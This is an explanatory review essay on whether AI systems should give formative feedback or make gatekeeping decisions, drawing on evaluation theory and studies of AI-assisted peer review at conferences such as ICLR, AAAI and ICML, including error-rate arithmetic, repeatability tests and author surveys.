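# AI feedback before a decision and AI judgment as the decision: evidence from science, education, code review and hiring

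## What separates feedback on work from a decision about it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now read research papers, student essays, changes to software and job applications. Some comment on the work so that its author can improve it. Others score it, approve it or reject it, and a single system can do both. Suppose a researcher gives a draft paper to an AI system in March, and it replies that the main experiment has no control group. The researcher knows the control group is in the appendix, so she ignores the comment and submits the paper to a conference. In May the conference runs the same system on every submission, the system makes the same mistake, and the conference rejects the paper. The mistake affected the outcome only in May, when the conference used the system's output as its decision instead of giving it to someone who knew the paper and was free to ignore the comment.

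The maker is the person whose work or application is being judged, such as an author, student, programmer or job applicant. The decider is whoever has formal power over the outcome, such as an editor, examiner, employer or the maintainer who controls what goes into a shared codebase. Formative feedback means comments that aim to improve the work, arrive while the maker can still change it, and carry no verdict. A gatekeeping judgment is a score, ranking or verdict that settles, or largely settles, whether the work or person gets through.

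Most of these systems are large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to follow instructions. The same model can comment on a paper or score it, depending on the request, so rewording the request can be enough to switch it between these roles.

### Where the distinction comes from

Evaluation theory, the study of how to judge programmes, products and people, made this distinction long before language models existed. In 1967 the philosopher Michael Scriven published an essay on how to judge new school curricula, which later appeared in German as *Die Methodologie der Evaluation* (1972). While a team is still developing a curriculum, someone can ask whether it teaches what it should and whether it takes up too much class time. The answers stay with the team, which uses them to revise. Scriven called this formative evaluation.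 Once the curriculum is finished, a school authority has to decide whether it beats the alternatives by enough to justify the cost. Summative evaluation helps the authority decide, and its results go to people outside the team. *Revisiting and Expanding Scriven's Fallacies About Formative and Summative Evaluation* (Clinton and Hattie, 2024) repeats an analogy from the evaluation theorist Bob Stake, in which the cook tasting the soup is formative and the guests tasting it is summative.

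Scriven argued that summative evaluation is useful too, and not just a necessary evil. The psychologist Lee Cronbach had claimed in 1963 that evaluation does more good when it improves a course still in development than when it appraises a product already on the market. Scriven answered with the primary-school books of the late 1950s, which were successful but racist, and which were driven out of schools only after a negative summative evaluation. The argument that some work should not pass, and that somebody has to say so, is therefore as old as the distinction between formative and summative evaluation.

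Scriven also advised keeping formative and summative evaluators separate where possible, because an evaluator who comes to identify with a project loses the independence needed to judge it. An institution that uses one AI system in both roles goes against this advice. The risk is different with a language model, which does not work alongside the author for months. An author who revises until the system raises no more objections has also prepared the paper for that system's decision, whether or not the paper is any better. This is one way gaming can occur, where changes to a work raise its evaluation without a matching rise in its quality.

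In 1969, Benjamin Bloom extended the terms from curricula to classroom tests. He thought that formative tests worked much better when kept separate from grading, according to the education researcher Dylan Wiliam's *Formative assessment and contingency in the regulation of learning processes* (2014). The best-known evidence is in Black and Wiliam's *Inside the Black Box* (1998), which drew on a review of about 250 sources. Experiments that strengthened formative assessment typically had effect sizes between 0.4 and 0.7. An effect size of 0.4 means that the average pupil in the experiment does as well as a pupil in the top 35% of those outside it. These experiments studied human teachers, so they are not evidence that AI feedback works, but they do explain why people hope for so much from feedback. *Inside the Black Box* also warns that where grades and rankings dominate, pupils look for the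 best marks instead of trying to learn, and avoid difficult tasks when they can.

Black and Wiliam call assessment formative only when someone uses the evidence to adapt the teaching. Wiliam later concluded that "formative" describes how people use the evidence, so calling the test itself formative is a category mistake. A teacher can use a test result to decide what to cover next week, and a university can use the same result to decide whom to admit. Wiliam adds that evidence suited to one use often suits the other badly, because it is generally easier to say where a student stands than what the student should do next. An AI system that scores work accurately may therefore still give poor advice.

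### The authority ladder

Several steps separate a private comment from a verdict, and the AI's output carries more weight at each one. The table shows this authority ladder with an ordinary use from each of four fields.

| Step | Research paper | Student work | Code change | Job application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private feedback to the maker | The author gets comments before submitting | The student gets comments on a draft essay | The programmer gets comments before asking for review | The applicant gets comments on a CV before sending it |
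| Advice to the human judge | The reviewer gets suggestions for improving a review | The teacher gets notes on passages to look at | The maintainer gets a list of possible bugs | The recruiter gets suggested interview questions |
| Official opinion on file | An AI review joins the human reviews | An AI report joins the examiner's report | An AI review appears beside the change for all to read | An AI assessment goes into the applicant's file |
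| Recommendation or screening score | AI scores determine which papers an expert reads | AI proposes a mark for the examiner to confirm | AI recommends that the maintainer approve the change | AI ranks the applicants for the recruiter |
| The decision itself | AI turns the paper away | The AI's mark stands | AI approves the change, and it goes in | AI rejects the applicant |

Scientific conferences have tried nearly every step between feedback and a decision. For its 2027 meeting, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, offers authors private comments from a Google system, which are kept out of the review process. Two years earlier, ICLR gave its reviewers optional AI suggestions, but the AI could not change a score. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 publications and institutional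 records, reports that 18,946 reviews received suggestions and that reviewers revised 5,031 of those reviews.

The 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) gave each of 22,977 papers a clearly labelled AI review alongside two human reviews. The conference rejected some papers at the end of this review phase. AAAI told its reviewers that the AI review would contain no ratings or recommendations.

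Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with AI as their main author, used AI scores to help decide which papers to accept. According to *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025), three language models reviewed 253 papers, and a human expert then assessed the 79 with the highest scores. The committee accepted 48. The models' scores largely settled the outcome for the 174 papers that no human expert assessed. Full decisions by AI are harder to find in science, and the ones that exist can be narrow. For example, AiraXiv, a platform for papers by human and AI authors, screens submissions for harmful material and may reject them automatically on that ground (Pan, Lu and colleagues, *AiraXiv*, 2026).

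Researchers disagree about how large a role AI should have in peer review. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) suggests that computer architecture could allow AI feedback for authors while keeping its ban on AI for reviewers. Wei, Holt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want AI to help authors, reviewers and the senior reviewers who weigh up the reports, but do not yet trust it to accept or reject papers on its own. The survey of the arms race argues more generally that success in one role does not justify giving AI a larger one. A system that writes helpful comments may still miss a flaw that should get a paper rejected.

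### Why the name of a step does not fix the role

An AI recommendation can be the decision in practice, even if the institution calls it feedback. Suppose an editor receives 400 AI recommendations in a year and follows all of them. Formally, the editor decided every case. The editor may have read each paper closely and agreed each time, or may have approved every recommendation without reading anything, in which case the recommendations were the decisions. The number of overrides is zero either way, so a better check would be to see what the editor does with a recommendation that is plainly wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when one's own evidence should have led elsewhere, is a reason not to assume the editor would reject it.

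ICAIS 2025, a conference on AI scientists, ran on AiraXiv, a platform whose AI reviews Pan and colleagues describe as feedback "rather than definitive gatekeeping decisions". Authors did treat them as feedback, posting new versions of about 19% of submissions during the short conference period. But three AI reviewers also evaluated each of the 114 submissions, and a human expert made the final decision. The AI scores matched those decisions fairly well: a randomly chosen accepted paper had a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one about 78% of the time. The experts may have reached similar views on their own, or the scores may have swayed them. The correlation doesn't show which happened, but if the scores swayed the experts, the AI reviews were part of the decision as well as feedback.

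A required pre-check can also act openly as a gate. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) proposes that conferences run an automated quality check on each paper before any person reads it. The check looks for unclear writing and basic errors of reasoning and does not judge the idea, but in the paper's worked design it turns back 200 of every 1,000 submissions. The paper calls it an "AI gate" and says that a conference unwilling to let AI reject papers can drop it. The same check would be formative feedback if authors were offered it a week before the deadline, with no obligation to pass.

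### What the same error costs in each role

Suppose a conference receives 10,000 submissions, of which 2,500 deserve to pass. These numbers are plausible, since NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, received 30,709 submissions in 2026, and Arbuzov and colleagues put its acceptance rate at about a quarter. Suppose also that an AI system judges both deserving and undeserving papers correctly 80% of the time.

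As a gate, the system passes 2,000 of the deserving papers and turns away 500. Those 500 are false rejections. Of the 7,500 undeserving papers it turns away 6,000 and passes 1,500, which are false acceptances. In general, if *D* of *N* papers deserve to pass, and the system is right on a share *p* of the deserving papers and a share *q* of the others, then

- false rejections = *D* × (1 − *p*)
- false acceptances = (*N* − *D*) × (1 − *q*)

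Undeserving papers are three times as common here, so the same error rate produces three times as many false acceptances as false rejections, and about 43% of the 3,500 accepted papers are undeserving. Accuracy of 80% is only slightly better than the roughly 75% a gate would get by rejecting every paper. A more lenient gate that was right on 95% of deserving papers but only 60% of the rest would reject fewer deserving papers (125) but accept more undeserving ones (3,000).

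Suppose the same system instead warns authors before the deadline when it judges a paper unready. It sends 6,000 warranted warnings and 500 false alarms. If an author needs two hours to check and dismiss a false alarm, the false alarms take 1,000 hours of researchers' time. That is a real loss, but all 500 papers can still be accepted. The 1,500 weak papers that drew no warning go on to human reviewers, as they would without the system. The loss stays limited because each comment is checked by someone who knows the work and wants it to succeed, while a decision gets such a check only if there is an appeal that provides it.

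This protection has limits. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. The AI reviewers made more incorrect points than the top-rated human reviewer, although their correct points were more often significant and well supported. An experienced author can discard the incorrect points, but a student may believe one and delete a sound argument, and someone with a weak paper may take a lack of criticism for approval. Scriven considered it a fallacy that formative evaluation can be less careful than summative evaluation. Clinton and Hattie report that he thought careless corrections midway could easily send a project in the wrong direction.

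The 500 false rejections alone also don't show that the gate is a bad idea, because human gates make the same kind of error. NeurIPS has twice sent a sample of papers to two separate committees, and each time the second committee rejected about half of what the first had accepted. The harm from an error also depends on the field. A false acceptance in code review can expose every user of a program to a security hole, while a job applicant who is wrongly rejected loses the job and may never find out why.

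### Three tests

Feedback should be judged by whether the work improves, and an AI decision by whether it makes fewer or less serious errors than the process it replaces. Activity is weak evidence of improvement. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) sent authors private AI comments on about half of 31,020 preprints. Over the next month, those papers had about an eighth more revisions than the rest, from a low base. The authors evidently did something with the comments, but a count of revisions cannot show that the papers improved.

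One thing that separates feedback from a decision is whether a person still exercises judgment, and a signature at the end does not prove that they do. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires reviewers who use a language model on a review to disclose it and submit their own original assessment. The organisers can then see whether the reviewer had a view of the paper apart from the model's text.

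*Can the person who made the work hold someone accountable for the outcome?* *Policy for AI in Reviewing*, from the quantum information conference QIP, holds reviewers fully responsible for every score and claim they submit, even when AI helped produce it. But a rejected author also needs contestability, the practical ability to learn the reasons, dispute them and have someone with the authority to change the decision reconsider it.

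A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. An AI gate might make better decisions than a committee even if nobody exercises judgment, and a conscientious reviewer might judge every paper personally and still choose worse. Private feedback passes the tests of judgment and accountability more easily, because the person who made the work chooses what to change and the usual decision-maker still has to decide. Its value depends mostly on whether the work improves.

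## Does AI feedback improve scientific papers and reviews?

A comment improves a paper only if it identifies something worth changing, the author acts on it, and the change makes the paper better. Researchers have measured the first two steps many times. The third is harder to measure because someone who knows the field has to compare the paper before and after the change, and most studies don't do this.

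### Unrequested comments on 15,000 preprints

Wang and colleagues ran the largest experiment, on 31,020 preprints, which are papers posted online before (or instead of) journal publication. The papers had appeared on the server arXiv in the first half of 2024. Within each of 150 fields, the team randomly chose which authors to contact. For 15,542 papers, they emailed the authors a private link to a review of their paper, some alternative titles and a grammar check. For the other 15,478, they sent nothing.

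Papers with feedback averaged 0.044 new versions over the following month, compared with 0.039 for papers without it. The 12.55% increase amounts to about one extra revision for every 200 papers, or fewer than 80 extra revisions in the whole experiment.

The effect on authors who read the comments was probably larger, since the average includes people who never opened the email. The comments also arrived one to five months after the paper went online, when many authors had presumably moved on. However, the comparison group got no email, and any message about an old preprint might remind its author to upload a version that was already finished. A placebo email would have tested this, but Wang and colleagues decided against one because a mass mailing without content would look like spam.

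They argue that authors did engage with the comments, and cite AI use over the next year as evidence. Among authors who had hardly used AI in their writing before, those who got feedback later posted abstracts with slightly more AI-generated text (an estimated 15.0%, against 14.2% for those who didn't). But an email advertising what AI can do might have had the same effect. The team's comparison of old and new versions is more relevant, but it showed only a tendency towards changes of substance over changes of wording.

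The effect was concentrated among authors with fewer advantages. Revisions rose by 19.9% on papers whose contacted authors all worked outside English-speaking countries, and by 26.4% on papers with shorter reference lists. They also rose by about a fifth among authors who were earlier in their careers and among those who were less cited. The estimates for the more advantaged groups were small and could be due to chance. A significant effect in one group but not in the other does not prove that the groups differ, so the pattern needs to be replicated. It is plausible, though, because authors with well-read colleagues nearby have often already heard the obvious criticisms.

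The experiment used AI models from early 2024, which were much weaker than today's. Better comments might prompt more revisions now. But many authors today would have already asked a chatbot for comments before posting, so unrequested comments might add less than they did then.

### Suggestions for 18,946 reviews

AI feedback can also go to the people who judge the paper. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial of optional AI suggestions to reviewers at ICLR 2025. An hour after a reviewer submitted a report, a chain of five language models processed it. Two drafted suggestions, a third merged them, a fourth removed errors and nitpicking, and the last put the result into a standard format. The models looked for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. They did not propose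 new criticisms or see the reviewer's scores, and only the reviewer and the conference's organisers could read the suggestions.

One reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The reviewer then received a suggestion to specify what else they wanted to know, since the paper already had results for Llama 2. They changed the question to one about Llama 3 on a particular dataset, which the authors could answer with an experiment.

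Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reports that received suggestions, compared with 9.4% of reports in the control group. The team had two AI researchers compare 100 pairs of original and revised reports without knowing which was which, and they preferred the revised report 89% of the time. The pairs came only from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of their suggestions, so this figure applies only to reviewers who took most of the advice. Overall, reviewers adopted only 17.7% of suggestions. Revised reports were also about 80 words longer on average, and Thakkar and colleagues cite research showing that people who rate reviews are easily swayed by length.

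The suggestions had little visible effect on outcomes. Authors' rebuttals were 6% longer when the reviewer was in the feedback group, and reviewers' replies were 5.5% longer. Average scores did not change significantly. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one report in the feedback group and 30.8% of papers with none, a difference that could be due to chance. This is mostly good news for a tool that advises judges, since its designers wanted to make reports clearer, not change verdicts. But scores on individual papers could still have risen or fallen in ways that cancelled out in the average.

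*What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 reviewers who had used the AI feedback tool and interviewed nine of them. Survey respondents rated its usefulness at 4.24 on average on a seven-point scale, which was not significantly different from the neutral midpoint. Several reviewers called the advice generic. One had requested an extra experiment and explained why it was needed, and then received a suggestion to ask why the authors had not run it. More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise their reviews.

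Yet some of the same people said that their reports had become clearer, more polite or more specific. Chen and colleagues explain this mixed reaction by suggesting that reviewers see their job as judging whether work is new and sound. They wanted help with that, but the tool helped with wording, and its feedback arrived when they considered the report finished. About 57% of this sample had revised a report, roughly double the rate in the trial, so these volunteers were probably more engaged than most. Their irritation also doesn't show whether the tool was worth having, because a clearer report mainly benefits the paper's authors, whom Chen and colleagues did not ask.

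### A private check before the deadline

Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) is the most ambitious attempt to improve papers themselves. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that a model reading a long, proof-heavy paper once cannot check every step before it runs out of working space. Running the model ten times and pooling the results catches more real errors, but the author then has to sift through perhaps a hundred supposed errors.

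PAT first divides the paper by theme into segments, such as the experiments or a group of proofs, and assigns more computing to the difficult ones. Separate review agents then check each segment, with the whole paper available as context. A final stage merges their reports, removes duplicates and uses web search to catch references or theorems that the models invented.

Google's researchers tested PAT on 26 mathematics and computer science papers containing 29 errors in equations or proofs that had led to corrections or retractions. PAT caught 26 of the 29 errors (89.7%), while a single request to the same underlying model caught 16 (55.2%). The test did not measure how many sound passages each method wrongly flagged. PAT ran on an older model when real authors used it, so the 89.7% rate may not apply to their papers.

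Those authors were preparing papers for two 2026 conferences: the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the main venues for theoretical computer science, and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The ICML programme alone covered about 4,500 papers. Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues report in *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program* that only a paper's authors could see the feedback, not reviewers or the conference's chairs. PAT also gave no rating, so an author could learn that a proof was broken without the discovery counting against her.

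Authors at both conferences answered a survey afterwards. The table gives the percentages that Jayaram and colleagues report in their paper on the tool.

| Authors' answers | STOC (124 responses) | ICML (733 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Would use PAT again | 97% | 92.1% |
| Found the feedback very or mostly helpful | 92.7% | 90.7% |
| Found the feedback mostly or entirely factual | 55.8% | 64.8% |
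| Found a significant gap in the theory that took over an hour to fix | 11.6% | 35.4% |
| Ran new experiments because of the feedback | Not reported | 31% |

Google's own sources give different figures for how many authors found PAT helpful. For STOC, *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* (Cohen-Addad and Woodruff, 2025) gives 97%, counting only respondents who agreed to have their answers published. The two STOC figures may both be right, since "helpful" is broader than "very or mostly helpful" and the respondents may differ.

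The ICML figures are harder to reconcile. The retrospective reports that 73.3% of 869 respondents, or about 637 people, answered "very" or "mostly" helpful. The higher figure, 90.7% of 733, is about 665 people, so it can't be the result of dropping some of the 869 respondents. Neither source explains the difference, so it seems safest to say that between about 73% and 91% of ICML respondents were satisfied.

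The questions about what authors did next are more informative. Of the ICML respondents whose papers contained theory, 35.4% said PAT had found a significant gap that took more than an hour to fix. Of those whose papers contained experiments, 31% ran new ones. The figure for theory gaps was lower at STOC, as one would expect from specialists in proofs, but one STOC author described "an embarrassingly simple bug that evaded us for months" and had to change or add seven or eight pages of technical content. Replacing a false proof with a correct one improves a paper, and no raters are needed to establish that. These accounts are the most direct evidence that AI feedback can improve a paper, although they come only from the authors.

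The surveys give only a rough idea of how often this happens, because authors chose whether to use PAT and then whether to respond. The 869 ICML responses represent fewer than one for every five papers. If theory papers were just as common among authors who did not reply, and none of those authors had found a serious gap, the 35.4% would fall to about 7%. The true figure is presumably between the two. The surveys also had no comparison group, so it is unclear how many gaps authors would have found anyway by rereading the paper or asking an ordinary chatbot.

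More than four in ten STOC respondents did not find the feedback mostly or entirely factual, but nine in ten found it helpful, presumably because researchers can usually tell a real error in their own proof from a false alarm.

Jayaram and colleagues also mention that researchers can use the tool to remove the obvious faults from a weak paper, so reviewers have to work harder to see that it is weak.

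### How good are the comments?

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, October 2026) reports the strongest result so far in AI's favour. The human reviews it used came from rapidPeer, a service that began at Harvard and gives academics comments on a draft before they submit it to a journal. rapidPeer pays experts well and tells them to be comprehensive and to help the author revise. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of the review they received as high or very high.

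The researchers took 124 papers with 134 of these reviews and had Claude Opus 4.8 review each paper twice, once with the human reviewers' guidelines and no tools, and once with instructions written for the task and access to web search. GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, then compared the AI and human reviews, and former editors of major journals judged a sample without knowing which reviews were AI-written.

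The AI reviews scored much higher than the human reviews on every criterion. They contained no invented sources, and incorrect claims were about a third as common as in the human reviews. An AI judge may favor AI prose, so the researchers also rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style and tested those. The editors' blind judgments also help guard against this bias. Earlier comparisons were less one-sided. King and Worthington cite one at the medical journal *BMJ Open*, where human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT, and one at a cardiology journal, where two editors rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

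rapidPeer's reviews are formative feedback, although the title uses the term "peer reviews". The service asks its experts not to focus on whether a paper meets a particular journal's standard. King and Worthington's result is therefore a strong argument for giving authors AI comments, but it does not show that AI would be better at choosing which papers to accept. The researchers also did not measure how much the papers improved after revision.

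In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, scientists split human and AI reviews of 82 papers into 2,960 criticisms and judged whether each was correct, important and supported by evidence. On average, 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms of a paper met all three criteria, compared with 48.2% for the human reviewer they rated best on that paper. However, the human's criticisms were more often correct, at 92.3% compared with 86.2% for GPT-5.2.

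GPT-5.2 was wrong more often than the human reviewers but still did better overall because more of its correct criticisms were important. This may be partly because the AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, while the human reviews averaged almost nine. The researchers regard that limit as a handicap for AI, but it also gives a reviewer good reason to leave out minor points such as typos.

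The two studies seem to contradict each other on accuracy, since King and Worthington found fewer incorrect claims in the AI reviews. Part of the explanation is which human reviewers the AI was compared with. GPT-5.2 was less accurate than the best human reviewer of each paper but more accurate than the lowest-rated one, whose criticisms were correct 79.1% of the time, though this second difference fell just short of statistical significance. Claude Opus 4.8 is also newer than any model in the earlier study. The material differed too, as many of the 82 papers came with supplementary files and code, and losing track of content across them was one of the main reasons for the AI reviewers' mistakes. Nobody can say which of these differences matters most without a study that varies them one at a time.

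AI reviewers also made more similar criticisms than human reviewers did. When the researchers paired criticisms from two different AI models, 21% of the pairs made the same point about the same part of the paper, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. Together, the three AI reviewers commented on 83% of the things that the human reviewers had criticised, but made only 46% of the human reviewers' criticisms. About a quarter of the AI criticisms were ones that no human reviewer had made, and 82% of those were correct. One AI review is therefore a useful addition to comments from an author's colleagues, but even a panel of AI reviewers is a poor replacement for them.

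### What authors say they want

Authors also seem to want AI for feedback more than for judgment. In *How do authors want to use AI for review?*, Lemberger, Mastboim and Rechavi (2026) gave researchers an AI review of a manuscript that human reviewers had already assessed, and asked how they would like to use such a tool. The 98 voters could each choose up to three uses. The most popular was checking one's own work before submission, followed by helping reviewers cross-check their reports. Hardly anyone wanted a journal that relied mainly on AI reviews, even with an editor overseeing them. Two of the three people who ran the study founded the company that makes the tool, and the third runs the service that supplied the human reviews.

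Leblanc and Picek (2026), in *To Trust or Not to Trust*, collected 56 responses at two small computer science venues. Both venues had added a labelled AI review to the human ones, as AAAI did on a far larger scale. Of the respondents, 96.4% said they would use AI to check a paper before submitting it, and 82.1% had used at least some of the AI's comments in their final version. They generally trusted the AI review less than the human ones.

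A common complaint was that the AI applied the wrong standard, for example by treating a short report on a competition entry as a full research article. One author received two accepts and a weak accept from the human reviewers, while the AI review averaged a weak reject. The AI review did not affect acceptance in this pilot.

Participants in both surveys were volunteers who knew which review came from AI. In Lemberger and colleagues' survey, they rated the human reviews higher for insight and scientific understanding, and both kinds about equally for clarity and politeness. King and Worthington's editors, who did not know the source, preferred the AI reviews. Newer models may explain some of that difference, as may prejudice against AI among people who know they are reading it.

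### From good comments to better papers

None of these studies had independent experts compare the finished papers with the drafts. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* measures how many of the human reviewers' criticisms of 20 computer architecture papers also appear in an AI review. Knowing these criticisms in advance can help authors prepare for them, but reviewers are sometimes wrong, so satisfying them does not necessarily improve the paper.

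Acceptance rates are also a poor measure of paper quality. If a conference accepts a fixed share of submissions, its acceptance rate stays the same even if AI feedback improves every paper. A single paper can also become more likely to be accepted just because it reads more smoothly. In their survey of the paper-review arms race, Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which repeated AI feedback raised a paper's evaluation without improving the science.

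A trial could measure the improvement directly. ICML offered PAT to almost any author who wanted it, but a lottery for places would have created a comparison group. A trial there would also have reached authors just before a deadline, when most are still revising, whereas the arXiv experiment had only about four revisions per hundred papers. Experts who did not know which authors had received feedback could then compare each draft with the submitted version, counting the errors removed and the sound arguments weakened or cut because a comment was wrong.

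## Can AI verdicts on scientific papers be relied on?

A comment can be useful if it is right about one thing, but reaching a verdict requires weighing all of a paper's strengths and weaknesses and holding it to the same standard as every other paper. AI may therefore be bad at choosing which papers to accept, even though King and Worthington found that its reviews can outscore those of well-paid human experts. Missed flaws also matter more in a verdict. Four good comments help an author even if the reviewer missed a fifth problem, but accepting the paper is a mistake if that problem invalidates the main result.

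### Does the AI's bar match the venue's?

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) reports the best result for AI verdicts. Its automated reviewer agreed with conference decisions about as well as two human committees agreed with each other when NeurIPS had both judge the same papers in 2021. This is a modest standard because human committees disagree a lot, but conferences currently accept it. The comparison is inexact because the AI and the human committees judged different sets of papers.

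The system's verdicts depended a lot on how the researchers described the standard. When they asked it to judge three workshop submissions by the standards of a top conference, it found that none were good enough. When they changed the instructions to describe a workshop, it found that one was good enough, the same one the workshop had accepted. The system seems to have ranked the three papers sensibly, but people had to tell it how high to set the standard.

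By default, many models set the bar for acceptance far too low. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), six AI reviewers rated the same 150 papers. When the papers carried a statement that no AI had been used, three of the six rated between 96% and 99% of them a weak accept or better. By comparison, ICLR 2026 accepted 27.4% of its submissions. Unless the 150 papers were extraordinarily good, a conference that accepted every paper these three reviewers rated that highly would reject very few of its submissions.

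A conference could instead accept the top quarter of the AI's ranking, whatever the scores. Adjusting the cutoff in a similar way improved accuracy in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026), which compared ratings by GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, with the papers' actual outcomes. The study measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Counting every score of 6 or more as an acceptance gave a kappa of about 0.05. Moving the cutoff until the model rejected about the right share of papers raised kappa to 0.29, which is still low. Averaging several ratings of each paper didn't improve the results with the fixed cutoff, because it removes random variation but leaves the scores just as high overall.

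### Does a paper get the same score twice?

Voss (2026), in *56.5% Score Drift*, describes a repeatability test by Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland. They had AI models review 200 ICLR papers ten times each under identical conditions, producing nearly 14,000 reviews. The most consistent model, GPT-6-Sol, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of the papers. Two other OpenAI models did so for just over 30%.

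Ten identical scores in a row is a demanding test, because if each review had a one-in-eighteen chance of departing from the paper's usual score, only about 56% of papers would get the same score all ten times. The scores also varied little, with all ten within one point of each other for 91.5% to 100% of papers, depending on the model. Voss regards even a one-point change between two readings of the same paper as a basic failure of reviewing. That seems too harsh, since two human reviewers often differ by more, and one point changes the decision only for papers near the cutoff. But a competitive conference has many papers near the cutoff, and those are the papers it most needs help with.

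*Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* found a similar result when AI systems rated the same papers twice. The two most consistent systems, which gave a rating without writing a review, changed their rating in 5% and 6% of cases.

A conference can reduce random variation by running a model several times and averaging the scores, but this doesn't help when the model changes. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) found that verdicts on the same papers change between model versions, so a conference would have to test its cutoff again after every update. Recent models could also tell who wrote some already decided papers from the titles alone, which is a problem for anonymous review when authors resubmit a rejected paper elsewhere.

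### Does broken reasoning change the verdict?

A reliable AI verdict has to get worse when the science does. Repeatability alone isn't enough, because a model that gave every paper an 8 would be perfectly repeatable. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, tested this by damaging the reasoning in nearly 150 papers about AI and language processing. They consider a paper sound when its method produces its results, the results support its conclusions, and the conclusions support its main finding.

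A language model then broke links in the chain. It might turn a correlation into a causal claim, add an invented 7% gain to a conclusion that reported a 5% gain, or lower a result from 0.907 to 0.807 without changing the conclusion based on it. For comparison, Dycke and Gurevych made edits that did not affect the science, such as switching to British spelling, adding small grammar mistakes and moving captions.

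The AI reviews of papers edited to damage their reasoning did not differ significantly from the AI reviews of the originals in how much they discussed soundness, how positive their remarks were, or what score they gave.

One altered claim may be a minor fault in a long paper, and a human reviewer might give the same score too. A language model made and checked the edits, so some may have done less damage than intended. The systems were from 2025 or earlier, and newer tools do find errors, as the test of Google's Paper Assistant Tool showed. But that test measured whether the tool mentioned the error, whereas Dycke and Gurevych measured whether the error changed the review as a whole. A system could list a fatal flaw as the sixth of ten weaknesses and still recommend acceptance.

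Finding one error is also no sign that a system has found the rest. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted 9 or 12 errors in each of 15 astrophysics papers and gave the papers to 12 AI reviewers. Two caught almost nothing. Among the other ten, catching one error in a paper hardly changed the chance of catching another. This matters little for feedback, because an author benefits from each error the AI finds. But if papers pass whenever the AI reports no errors, some flawed papers will pass by chance. A second system would help only partly, because when one system tended to miss the errors in a paper, the others were somewhat more likely to miss them too.

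### Judging what is worth doing

Reviewers also have to judge whether research is important and likely to work, which is harder to test because there is often no agreed answer. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) looked for cases where experts agree. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research. Experienced safety researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then kept only scores that a researcher was strongly confident in, and pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five.

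This left 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the proposal that the researchers preferred in 60% of them, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. Almost every model was statistically hard to distinguish from a coin toss. Each model's margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so the test provides little evidence about which models are better.

General ability did not seem to help much. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol performed near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

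The result is less damning for AI than it looks, for two reasons. First, the test treats the researchers' preferences as the right answers, and they may have been wrong about which research would pay off. They agreed with one another only 53% of the time before any discussion or filtering. Second, Fable 5 did better on some kinds of pairs than others. It was right on 69% of the 74 pairs where the proposals addressed different questions. Its overall score of 60% implies that it got only about four of the other 18 pairs right, where both proposals addressed the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models focus too much on how well such proposals answer the question. A conference mostly compares papers on different questions, so the 69% is probably the more relevant figure.

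### An official review without a score

AAAI-26 used AI to criticise papers and left the verdict to people. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that reviewed all 22,977 papers. The system assessed each paper in five stages: story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to check calculations and search the web for earlier work, and it criticised and revised its own draft review. The reviews took less than a day in total and cost under $1 per paper.

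Authors and committee members could then fill in a questionnaire about each AI or human review, and the organisers received 5,834 responses. The table shows the main answers about the AI reviews. The remaining respondents were neutral.

| Statement about the AI review | Who answered | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was useful | Everyone | 53.9% | 20.2% |
| It found concerns that a human would have had difficulty catching | Committee | 46.6% | 21.3% |
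| It missed points that a human would probably have caught | Committee | 49.4% | 14.0% |
| It changed my evaluation of the paper | Committee | 13.8% | 55.6% |
| It raised important points that the human reviews left out | Authors | 34.4% | 37.6% |

Respondents rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest gap was in identifying technical errors, at 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2. Respondents also thought the AI was more likely to overemphasise minor issues. This is an annoyance in feedback, where the author can skip minor points, but it would be a serious weakness in a verdict, which depends on giving each fault the right weight.

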